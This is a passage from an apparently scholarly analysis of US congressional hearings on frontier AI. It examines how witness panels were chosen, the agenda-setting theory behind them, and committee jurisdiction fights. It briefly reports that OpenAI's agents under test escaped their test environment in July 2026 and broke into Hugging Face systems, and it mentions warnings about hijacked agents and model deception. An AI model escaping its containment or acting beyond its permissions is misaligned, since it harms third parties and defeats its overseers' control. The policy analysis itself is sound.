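In the main count, research organisations supplied 5 of the 13 witnesses in 2023 and 2024 (38 percent) and 5 of the 11 in 2025 and 2026 (45 percent), while industry witnesses fell from 6 to 2. The count supports the complaint only on security witnesses, who rose from none to three and seem to have taken places from companies rather than researchers.

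Grouping witnesses by what they talked about gives a slightly different answer. The share who mainly addressed danger from AI systems fell from 54 percent of the earlier witnesses (7 of 13) to 45 percent of the later ones (5 of 11). The drop comes from industry witnesses, because Altman and Amodei both testified about danger in 2023. Safety researchers in the full sense made up 4 of the 13 earlier witnesses and 4 of the 11 later ones.

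The shift probably looks obvious because people compare hearings about risk in 2023 with hearings about anything to do with AI in 2025. Safety researchers in the full sense fall from 31 percent of witnesses in the four earlier hearings in the main count to 18 percent in all six later hearings in the table. But the earlier subcommittee also held off-topic hearings, and its panels on journalism and deepfakes had no safety researchers. With those hearings included, the share was already 19 percent in 2023 and 2024.

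The share of witnesses from research organisations varied far more between committees than between periods. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee drew 5 of its 13 witnesses in the main count from these organisations, and Hawley's panel drew 4 of its 5. Senate Banking had 1 of 4, and House Energy and Commerce had 1 of its 2 known witnesses. Senate Commerce and House Homeland Security, with 4 witnesses each, and the House China committee, with 3, had none.

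That last number weakens the claim that researchers kept their place on witness lists. Without the "Rogue AI" hearing, the main count for 2025 and 2026 has one research witness out of six, or 17 percent, so the complaint would have looked fairly convincing in August 2026.

The evidence for a shift in either direction is weak. If *p* is the researchers' share and *n* the number of witnesses in each period, the standard error of the change is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), or about 0.20. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 47. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats each witness as an independent draw, while staff put each panel together as a whole. The effective sample is therefore closer to seven hearings than to 24 people. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 percent would require about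 80 witnesses in each period, or some 20 panels of four.

Seven hearings are still enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Hawley's panel included three safety researchers, so it is false that safety researchers no longer get invited or that Republican chairs won't call them.

### The witnesses who fit two groups

Several witnesses could have had a different letter, and Margaret Mitchell is the best example. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists her as a former research scientist at Google. By then she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the employer rule makes her an industry witness. That label is odd because she came to describe what she had seen inside Google. Leach puts her under both AI ethics research and the technology industry.

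The rest of that September 2024 panel is just as hard to classify. William Saunders had left OpenAI, and the committee gave no current employer for him. David Evan Harris worked for a California policy group and also held a post at Berkeley. If Mitchell, Saunders and Harris were all counted as researchers, all four panelists would be researchers, and the researcher share for 2023 and 2024 would rise from 38 to 62 percent, so the share would appear to decline in the later period.

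The same exercise can also lower the early research share. Leach codes Gary Marcus and Bengio as both academia and technology industry. If they count as industry and the September 2024 witnesses keep their original categories, the research share falls to 3 of 13, or 23 percent.

Among the later witnesses, Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who now runs a small research nonprofit. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told senators that he had resigned partly to speak more freely about the industry, so his old job is weak evidence that he represented it. Jassi Pannu's quoted answers were about screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could be classified as security. Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI developers set up to work on safety, and could be counted as a researcher. Moving Kokotajlo and Pannu out of the research group lowers its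 share of later witnesses to 27 percent, while moving Meserole into it instead raises the share to 55 percent.

Depending on a few debatable choices, the early share could be from 23 to 62 percent and the later share from 27 to 55 percent. The same witness lists could therefore show a sharp fall, a sharp rise or no change.

Leach argues that industry dominated the 2023 and 2024 hearings and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people. Eight of them (38 percent) are purely "Tech Industry". Adding Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell makes eleven, and adding the former insiders Saunders and Helen Toner makes thirteen (62 percent). The abstract's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong for most of that range. Even the low figure weakens the claim that witness lists shifted from safety researchers to industry, because companies were already the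 largest group when safety researchers were supposedly the main witnesses.

### What a witness list reveals about the chair

The Senate Banking hearing of June 2026 is another example of the chair's control over the witness list. Three days before it, the ranking member, Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the chair, Tim Scott, that the hearing would "be missing several key witnesses", including officials from the Trump administration (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The panel announced in *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) included no administration officials.

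Sarah Myers West was the only research witness at that hearing. She testified about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy and the public, according to the AI Now Institute (2026). She was the obvious candidate for the witness slot the minority usually gets. If Warren chose her, Scott himself probably wanted no researchers.

The same correction makes little difference to the "Rogue AI" panel. Under the usual quotas, the ranking member, Andy Kim, would have chosen one or two of the five witnesses. Even if he chose two of the three safety researchers, Hawley must have chosen the third.

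The witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing fit its purpose, though Ted Cruz had already stated that purpose himself. In the committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he explained that he wanted to remove restraints on AI companies and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The notice added that the four witnesses represented the infrastructure, hardware and software parts of the AI supply chain, which made them sensible people to ask about what is holding up data centres and chips. Because the hearing was not meant to be about frontier AI risk, it can't show that hearings about risk had changed.

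The House Homeland Security hearing of 4 June 2026 is a better test. According to the committee's *The AI Security Landscape*, the panel included a Google vice-president, the head of the developers' Frontier Model Forum and the chief executive of a security start-up. No one came from a university or an independent safety group. Yet the law firm Pillsbury describes a discussion centred on frontier models with advanced hacking abilities, AI agents that act partly on their own, and AI-written code that people can't review fast enough. The first two are central cases of frontier AI risk, so the witnesses' employers were a poor guide to the hearing's subject.

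Security witnesses can be hard to separate from safety researchers. Jonathan Dambrot, who runs the security company Cranium AI, gave a warning that a safety researcher might also have given, telling lawmakers that a hijacked AI agent "could autonomously conduct cyber operations at machine speed", as MeriTalk reported. The two groups differ mostly in the remedies they propose. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos asked on 30 September for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack, according to Liu. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, wanted independent tests throughout a model's development. A panel of only security witnesses could therefore still address risk, but members would probably hear more about defending networks than about changing how companies build AI.

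A witness list can also make a chair's goals look much broader than they are. Hawley was promoting a liability bill, but only one of his five witnesses, the law professor Paul Ohm, specialized in liability. Kokotajlo instead asked that the government get companies to use less of their computing power to automate AI research. From the panel alone, one might guess that Hawley wanted to slow AI development down.

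### Five explanations for the differences between panels

Witness lists may not have shifted overall, but a committee that calls four executives is clearly doing something different from one that calls three safety researchers. Five explanations for this difference are worth comparing. Hawley's hearing helps to separate them because it combined a Republican chair, a homeland security committee, a three-year-old issue and a forthcoming bill.

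The change of majority could explain a shift from safety researchers to industry. Republicans took the Senate from Democrats in January 2025 but already controlled the House, so a party effect should appear in Senate panels and leave House panels much as they were. Republican chairs should call more companies and fewer safety researchers. Senate Commerce and Senate Banking both fit this pattern. The "Rogue AI" panel was the opposite, with three safety researchers and nobody from an AI company, though OpenAI's chief executive had declined an invitation that the company received five days before the hearing.

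Hawley is an unusual Republican. Roll Call reported that his party colleagues on the subcommittee mostly kept closer to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Party may well affect what a typical chair does, but individual chairs can depart from that pattern.

A more serious problem is that the before-and-after comparison in the Senate cannot separate the effect of party control from the effect of committee, because both changed together. Every hearing from the earlier period came from one Judiciary subcommittee, and none of the later hearings in the table did. The Republican Marsha Blackburn chaired that subcommittee by May 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). A frontier-risk hearing under Blackburn would have been far more informative than another one from Commerce.

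Under the committee explanation, panels follow jurisdiction, whichever party is in charge. Commerce hears from companies, Banking from experts on trade and the economy, and homeland security committees from people who defend networks. House Homeland Security's hearings support this. In the previous Congress, its Republican leaders held a hearing on using AI for "the security and defense of our homeland", according to the committee's published record, and security remained its theme in 2026. It has another hearing scheduled for 10 December. The committee's *Not If, But When* lists the chief executive of Dragos, a policy officer from the company Armadin, the head of an industrial cybersecurity coalition and a fellow from AI Now, but again no safety researcher.

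Hawley's panel had only one security witness out of five, even though the Senate's homeland security committee has a similar jurisdiction. Jurisdiction seems to be a good guide to what a committee does by default, but a chair with other priorities can depart from it.

Researchers had 4 of 9 places in the main count in both 2023 and 2026, though they should have had fewer after 2023 if the maturity of the issue were decisive. This is compatible with Dye's theory if rogue agents counted as a new problem, and the witnesses were well suited to one. Kokotajlo told the senators that METR had spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating one of the incidents, so Chris Painter, METR's president, knew things that almost nobody else outside OpenAI did.

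But the December hearing counts against this view. It will deal with frontier AI and encryption, a very new topic. OpenAI and Anthropic had only just disclosed weaknesses in encryption, as Hashim and colleagues report. On Dye's theory, the committee should have called a professor of cryptography, but none is on the witness list. Perhaps the committee chose its witnesses before the news came out. Novelty may also bring in researchers only when a chair is looking for them.

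The stage of a bill gives the clearest prediction for the 30 September hearing, but that prediction was wrong. Hawley had announced his bill the day before, and by 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Another AI bill, from Hawley and Blumenthal, was already pending. If the stage of a bill shaped the witness list, trade associations and unions should already have begun to replace researchers. But four of the five witnesses came from research organisations, and none represented a trade association.

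Senate Banking's June hearing fits the explanation better. Several bills to restrict chip exports to China were pending at the time, and senators promoted them at the hearing, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Warren and other members called for a markup. The panel included a technology trade association, as the explanation would predict. But neither hearing was formally on a bill, so neither fully tests the explanation. Hawley may also not have been counting supporters yet. If he was still trying to convince colleagues that a problem existed, he had good reason to call the people who found it.

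The fifth and last possible explanation is that only a few people can explain frontier AI to a committee. If so, the same witnesses should recur, and to some extent they do. Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft appeared in both 2023 and 2025. Dragos and AI Now each have places on two of the 2026 panels, counting the one in December. A scholar at the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at three House AI hearings within three months.

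By contrast, no safety researcher in the table appears twice. The supply of these witnesses was evidently not exhausted, and House Homeland Security could presumably have found one by June 2026 if it had wanted to. Supply does help explain why September differed from June, though. The July disclosures about OpenAI's agents gave METR and others a real case to describe, when much of what they could offer before was forecasts and laboratory results.

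Of the five explanations, only the maturity explanation would have predicted Hawley's panel, and only with the allowance for new problems. The explanations seem to leave out the chair as an individual. Hawley was the ranking member when Blumenthal ran the earlier hearings, and the September 2024 announcement from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, presented that hearing as a joint project. Hawley had heard years of testimony from people like Russell and Toner before he could choose his own panel. If this is right, the "Rogue AI" hearing resembles the 2023 hearings because one of the same senators led it. But a chair's personality could be used to explain any panel, so this explanation needs a test specified in advance.

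Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want action on AI's rapid growth, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Hawley will lose his chair as a result. Hashim and colleagues count three detailed frontier AI bills that members have drafted or introduced, and some of the new chairs may hold legislative hearings on them.

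The explanations predict different witnesses at those hearings. If party matters most, safety researchers should get more places under Democratic chairs, even at hearings on a bill. If the stage of a bill matters most, trade associations and unions should start to displace them whichever party chairs the committee. House Homeland Security offers the simplest comparison because its jurisdiction will stay much the same while its chair changes party. If the first AI panel under a Democratic chair there still consists mainly of security companies, that will support the committee explanation over the party explanation.

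## Agenda-setting: attention and committee jurisdiction

Senate Commerce and House Homeland Security approached AI so differently that the choice of committee matters. In Baumgartner and Jones's account of agenda-setting, many large changes in American policy happen when a committee loses control of an issue.

### How a small group controls an issue and then loses it

Baumgartner and Jones start from the limits of attention. Congress deals with thousands of issues, but members can follow only a few closely, so they leave most issues to specialists. On a typical issue, the specialists are one or two committees, a federal agency and the industry with the most at stake. Political scientists call such a group a policy subsystem, and Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly if it keeps nearly everyone else out.

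A policy monopoly relies partly on rules, such as one that sends every bill on a subject to the same committee. It also relies on a favourable policy image, which is how the public understands the issue. If people think of pesticides as the reason food is cheap, a member from a city has little reason to question the agriculture committees' work. Critics may win small adjustments, but negative feedback then restores stability, much as a thermostat steadies the temperature of a room.

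The monopoly is in danger when critics find a description of the problem that interests outsiders. If they persuade people that pesticides are poisoning rivers, for example, an environmental committee can argue that it has jurisdiction over pesticides too. Its chair calls different witnesses, the press reports what they say, and other committees take an interest. Each change makes the next more likely, which is positive feedback, and the old group may lose within a few years the control it had held for decades. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, call this "subsystem collapse", meaning that "interests not generally supportive of the involved industry" enter the policy process in important ways. They accept that collapse is a matter of degree.

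A committee's interest in an issue can also come before the new description of it. A chair who wants jurisdiction over the issue may promote that description, so it can be hard to tell which led to the other.

The theory is usually called punctuated equilibrium because it predicts long quiet periods separated by short bursts of change. Baumgartner and Jones note in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that earlier researchers had mostly tried to explain either the quiet periods or the bursts. They wanted to show that the same institutions, run by people with limited attention, produce both.

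### Enthusiasm and criticism

Attention to an issue sometimes helps the people in charge of it. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones distinguish between attention driven by enthusiasm and attention driven by criticism.

When a new technology seems promising, Congress hurries to support it with an agency, a budget and perhaps a committee of its own. Public enthusiasm soon fades, but the new institutions remain, generally run by people who believe in the technology, and they can shape policy for decades.

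Criticism usually comes from people the existing arrangement left out. They lose as long as only insiders decide, so they try to get more people involved. If they succeed, Congress may split up the agency, create a separate regulator or give more committees a say.

A count of hearings therefore means little without some idea of their tone. Twenty hearings on how to build more reactors would count the same as twenty on whether reactors are safe, but the two sets would push policy in opposite directions.

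### The rise and fall of the nuclear monopoly

Nuclear power is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case because it attracted enthusiasm first and criticism later. After the first atomic bombs in 1945, Congress put nearly everything nuclear under two bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, developed the technology and later also regulated civilian reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from the House and Senate, oversaw the commission.

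The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was unusually powerful. It had exclusive jurisdiction over bills on civilian and military nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, and it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with legislative authority. A 1982 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called its relationship with the Atomic Energy Commission symbiotic. The two made many basic decisions in private and announced them afterwards.

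Other members of Congress knew much less. In 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring the Joint Committee's members to report to their own chambers every year, because many of their colleagues felt poorly informed about nuclear matters. The Atomic Energy Commission did not object, but thought the existing reports and the committee's many public hearings already met the need.

Even this monopoly was incomplete. Power Magazine recounts that the committees that controlled spending resented the new Joint Committee. In 1951 the Senate largely gave way and let three Joint Committee members sit with its appropriators on atomic matters. The House never did, and the two sides kept fighting.

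Baumgartner and Jones traced the monopoly's decline by coding magazine articles and congressional hearings according to whether their subject was favorable to the industry, such as plans for new plants, or unfavorable, such as accidents. In the early years the Joint Committee dominated the few hearings that were held, and most of the subjects were favorable. From the late 1960s the number of hearings rose sharply as other committees began holding their own, and most of the subjects became unfavorable. Scientists who disagreed with the commission, environmental groups and reporters gave those committees material for their questions.

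Coding hearings by subject measures their tone only roughly. The Joint Committee also held hearings on health effects and nuclear waste, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a guide to the committee's published record. Its 1957 hearings on radioactive fallout filled 2,216 printed pages but included only one or two sharp exchanges, so a friendly committee can discuss a danger at length without threatening anyone. The change in who held the hearings is probably stronger evidence than the change in their subjects.

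In 1974 Congress also voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission and give its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Joint Committee ended in 1977. Congress sent the committee's files to whichever committees now had jurisdiction and ordered copies where more than one had it, according to the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, too late to explain the monopoly's collapse, though it made a recovery harder. Utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors, and they never finished any of those they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

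Economics could also explain the decline of nuclear power. Reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, while demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Some of the extra cost came from new safety rules, which critics in Congress had helped bring about, so the political and economic explanations overlap. Baumgartner and Jones's counts can't show how many reactors utilities would have built if the Joint Committee had kept its power.

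### How committees claim new issues

A committee can't take a bill that belongs to another committee, but it can hold a hearing on almost anything. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, argue that ambitious chairs exploit this difference. A hearing without a bill lets a chair claim a new issue early, in the hope of getting its bills later. It can also push a reluctant rival committee to act, presumably because that committee's chair doesn't want to look idle or lose the issue.

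A study based on interviews with committee staff and every committee hearing on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986 found that the mix of committees holding hearings changed considerably over time. This was true both of hearings on bills and of nonlegislative hearings, which don't consider a bill. Nonlegislative hearings were especially important in redefining issues and in chairs' attempts to move into other committees' jurisdictions.

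All four issues became the subject of major political fights. That makes them good for studying how a committee takes over an issue, but they provide little evidence of how often chairs try this and fail. Many hearings on obscure subjects must have produced no result.

David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) explains how a claim can become lasting jurisdiction. A committee's jurisdiction comes partly from the written rules of its chamber and partly from precedent, which King compares to common law. When a bill fits no existing category, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, recommends a committee, and later bills on the same subject tend to go to that committee too. King thought that when the rules were occasionally rewritten, the new rules mostly recorded changes that precedent had already made.

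Members can take advantage of this by writing bills that suit their own committees. A bill that sets standards for AI products seems to suit Commerce, while one that lets people sue over the same products seems closer to Judiciary's work. Hearings help a committee show that it knows the subject, but on King's account they are preparation, and the committee gains lasting control only when it starts receiving the bills.

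A committee can also show its interest in a subject through its name. House Judiciary has a Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet, but the name alone doesn't entitle it to handle a bill on rogue AI agents. The Future of Life Institute describes the subcommittee's jurisdiction as the courts, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology.

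### Did the AI hearings lead or follow?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Political scientists would call this a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws political attention to a problem. The timeline below lists it with some of the main hearings, news reports and proposals.

| Date | Event | Kind |
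|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Technology |
| May–Sept 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds three hearings on AI rules | Hearing |
| Sept 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish an outline for legislation | Proposal |
| Sept 2024 | The same subcommittee hears from industry insiders | Hearing |
| 10 Sept 2025 | Senate Commerce subcommittee discusses the White House's AI plan; Cruz releases a draft bill | Hearing and proposal |
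| 17 Dec 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee examines AI and biosecurity | Hearing |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security subcommittee examines AI and hacking | Hearing |
| 10 June 2026 | Press reports describe competing Democratic plans to regulate AI | Press |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Focusing event |
| 10 Aug 2026 | Nineteen House Democrats ask for hearings with AI chief executives | Request |
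| 14–15 Sept 2026 | Several outlets cover warnings about AI and Congress's failure to agree on rules | Press |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Hawley announces a liability bill | Proposal |
| 30 Sept 2026 | Hawley's disaster subcommittee holds the "Rogue AI" hearing | Hearing |
| 7 Oct 2026 | Cantwell publishes principles for AI regulation | Proposal |

The September hearing followed the break-in by two to three months, the House Democrats' request by seven weeks and the mid-September coverage by about two weeks. Congress's usual August recess accounts for some of the delay.

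Many of the proposals were older than the break-in. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats in June as already split between working on a compromise and demanding sweeping regulation. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that by 14 September members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The break-in probably gave some of these proposals a better chance of being noticed, but neither it nor the hearing inspired them.

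The House Homeland Security hearing on 4 June is harder to explain as a reaction to the news, since it came weeks before the disclosures about OpenAI's agents. At least one committee was already paying attention to this kind of danger. The 2023 hearings look more like interest that followed publicity and then faded. They came about six months after ChatGPT made AI famous, and the same subcommittee held only one hearing in 2024 that was mainly about frontier AI.

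It is normal for congressional hearings to follow the news. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) compared front-page stories in the *New York Times* with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. More coverage of a topic led to more hearings on it. Each extra story had a larger effect during a "media storm", a sudden surge to a very high level of coverage.

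Walgrave and colleagues give two reasons for expecting this. First, committees can hold only so many hearings, so they ignore most new information and carry on with what they were doing. Second, when coverage surges, members realise that they may have neglected something and rush to act before their rivals do. Walgrave and colleagues don't claim that newspapers caused the hearings by themselves, since front-page stories also reflect real events. With AI, too, it is hard to separate the effect of the Hugging Face incident from the effect of the stories about it.

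If autumn 2026 was a media storm, several committees should have taken up AI quickly. Some of this happened, but less than the theory suggests. House Republicans had their own reasons to hold back. On 29 September, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation. Members also had midterm elections to fight. Party leaders can slow a rush of hearings, and a ten-year average of hearings won't predict when they will.

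Hearings that follow the news are also consistent with Baumgartner and Jones's theory. In their account of nuclear power, critics, reporters and committees influenced each other, and who moved first mattered little compared with whether new committees became involved and stayed involved.

By that standard, the AI record gives the theory some support. Hearings on frontier AI spread from one Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024 to three other committees in 2025 and 2026. However, two of the three were working within their usual subjects. A committee that deals with public health took up biosecurity, and one that deals with homeland security took up hacking. Such hearings involve much less conflict than the fight over nuclear power did.

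The spread across committees also looks smaller under a looser definition of a relevant hearing. The Senate Homeland Security Committee, the parent of Hawley's subcommittee, was not new to AI in 2026. It had held a broad hearing on AI's risks and opportunities in March 2023, two months before the first Judiciary hearing.

More attention to AI may not mean more attention to frontier AI risk. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations members say they will pursue once Democrats take control in January 2027. The categories include AI companies, but also Nvidia and chips, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Committee staff who spend the spring on chip sales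 will have less time to examine frontier risks such as rogue AI agents.

### Is there an AI monopoly to break?

The nuclear story applies only if there is a monopoly for critics to attack, and it is not clear that AI has one. Senate Commerce came closest to the enthusiastic pattern in September 2025. Fifteen senators attended its subcommittee's hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified, and the Republicans supported his approach. On the same day, Cruz released a draft bill that would let companies ask for two-year waivers from some federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). His wider plan included preventing "burdensome" state rules.

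A friendly committee, a friendly administration and a grateful industry are much of what a policy monopoly needs. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Johnson was also talking about a "partnership" with AI companies. But the insiders were divided. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in Senate Commerce, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. When nuclear power was at its height, the Joint Committee rarely faced a major reactor builder that sided with the critics.

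AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission either. The nearest thing was the AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested models. More than 45 technology companies, industry groups and safety advocates asked the Senate Commerce Committee to make it permanent, according to the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Their joint support doesn't fit neatly into either category, because companies could see the institute as help for their industry while safety advocates could see it as the beginning of oversight.

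AI policy therefore seems to be at an earlier stage than nuclear power was in the late 1960s. Congress is hearing enthusiasm and criticism at the same time, before it has decided which institutions will be in charge. If so, the main contest is over who gets control first, and a committee that wins now could have an advantage for years.

### Why a disaster subcommittee held the "Rogue AI" hearing

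The simplest explanation is that Hawley chaired the subcommittee, and chairs can interpret their subjects generously when there is no bill.

The topic also had some connection to disasters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, to assess catastrophic risks, including those from new technologies. If an AI system shut down power stations, FEMA would have to respond regardless of why the system did it. Still, the hearing was mainly about how companies test AI agents and who should pay for the damage, which has little to do with disaster relief.

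Hawley could also have held the hearing in the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which he chaired and where he had held a hearing on chatbots and children in September 2025. Judiciary is a more natural place to discuss lawsuits. He may have preferred the disaster subcommittee because its parent committee has easier subpoena rules, because a hearing there made AI sound more like a catastrophe, or just because it had a free date.

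Talbert and colleagues would offer a more strategic reading. Senators were negotiating AI rules mainly in Commerce, whose chair, Cruz, wanted light regulation. A hearing elsewhere let Hawley take testimony from witnesses who wanted much more regulation, without Cruz's permission. The hearing fits their idea of pressuring a rival committee better than the idea of claiming an issue, because a liability bill would be unlikely to go to Homeland Security. On King's account, the disaster subcommittee gained nothing permanent.

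There is little sign that the pressure worked. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported the day before the hearing that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A week after the hearing, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Commerce, published a framework proposing a federal role in testing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But Cantwell was not the reluctant chair, and her staff had probably started work on the framework before the hearing.

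### Attention without influence

This evidence may seem to show only that members were talking about AI. Hearing counts measure attention, and a committee can give an issue much attention without changing it.

Congressional attention can change what agencies do. Agencies learn from hearings on new problems what Congress cares about, according to Lewallen, Theriault and Jones in *Field Hearings and Congressional Oversight*. For example, after the Department of Homeland Security was created, committees held more hearings on terrorism, which drew the department's attention away from disaster preparation and recovery. This shift required no new law, and a subcommittee responsible for disasters would not have welcomed it. Agencies also spend many hours preparing testimony and answers, which suggests they think hearings matter.

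Other members can also learn from the decision to hold a hearing. When a senator who has always wanted to regulate AI says it is dangerous, colleagues learn little, because they expected it. But if a hearing takes time and effort that would be worthwhile only when the evidence is good, they can learn something from the decision to hold one. *Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen 1998) uses a mathematical model to show that even committees with extreme views can pass on useful information this way. The result requires hearings to take time and effort and to have some informative content of their own.

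Hawley probably lost little, on balance, by holding the "Rogue AI" hearing. It took staff time and annoyed some of his party, but it also got him national coverage on a popular issue. If a chair would gain from a hearing whatever the evidence, we can infer little about the evidence from the decision to hold one. The inference is stronger for the December 2025 biosecurity hearing, which was unlikely to bring anyone much publicity.

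Hearing counts can also miss attention that takes place outside hearings. As Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer ran a series of private AI Insight Forums in 2023, and a policy roadmap followed in 2024. House Democrats set up their own AI commission in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, 2025).

The objection is right about what the counts can prove. Baumgartner and Jones could point to a dismantled agency, an abolished committee and a collapse in reactor orders, but the AI hearings have no such results yet. The best available test of whether attention is turning into power is the argument over which committees should handle AI in the next Congress.

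### The fight over a new AI committee

Several Democrats have decided that the existing committees can't handle AI. Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI, a special panel set up for one subject. He was responding to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that a race to build self-improving AI could destroy humanity (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). He wanted the panel to have subpoena power and to recommend legislation. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján also called for a select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

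The idea of a select committee became more important after the midterms because Chris Van Hollen was challenging Schumer to lead the new Democratic majority. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper wrote to both men about their plans for AI and suggested a select committee that could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2026). The proposal was partly about visibility from the start, since the committee would also keep a "constant spotlight" on AI and help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on the issue.

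Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), he argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate and that a joint committee could gather experts and develop bipartisan legislation. He also promised to strengthen the existing committees' oversight and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda. Sixteen senators publicly backed Schumer and six backed Van Hollen, though most had not taken a clear position.

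Schumer's answer would leave the existing chairs in charge, which may appeal to senators who are about to become chairs. Van Hollen's would give other senators a new way to work on the subject. Neither man described his answer this way, but a leadership race is a good time to ask who would gain and lose jurisdiction.

*Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) covers a debate among Senate Democrats over the quickest way to set limits on AI. During that debate, Ted Cruz objected to a new committee. King's theory would predict his objection, because Cruz chaired Commerce, the committee at the centre of Senate AI policy. But Cruz also opposes heavy regulation and is about to lose his chair. A stronger test would be whether the next Democratic chair of Commerce also objects, since that person would share the party's goals but have jurisdiction to protect.

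Some Democrats have looked for ways around such conflicts. The House Democratic commission made the party's senior members on Science and on Energy and Commerce its ex officio co-chairs, so neither had much reason to see it as a rival. Cantwell asked Commerce and Banking to hold a joint hearing with the commerce secretary on 17 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). A joint hearing requires the two chairs to cooperate but does not require a new committee.

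*Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hickenlooper has also compared the regulation of frontier models to that of nuclear weapons and airplanes. The nuclear precedent is mixed for his committee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was effective because it alone controlled the bills and much of the information, and for decades it used that power to promote the technology it oversaw. A panel that only complements other committees would be less likely to become an ally of the industry, but it would also be much easier to ignore.

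A closer precedent is the select committee on climate change that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created in 2007. After John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, objected, Pelosi agreed that it would have no power to report bills. It held many hearings under Ed Markey. The major climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce, after Democrats had replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman as chair. Republicans closed the select committee in 2011. It may have helped build support for the bill, but replacing the chair of the committee with jurisdiction probably did more.

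## Framing: how the hearings described the problem

Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley framed the problem differently, and each framing, or "policy image" in Baumgartner and Jones's terms, suggests its own cause and remedy. In May 2025 Cruz told the Senate Commerce Committee that heavy regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. In September 2026 Hawley told his disaster subcommittee that reckless companies were the problem.

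### How to tell whether a hearing changed the description

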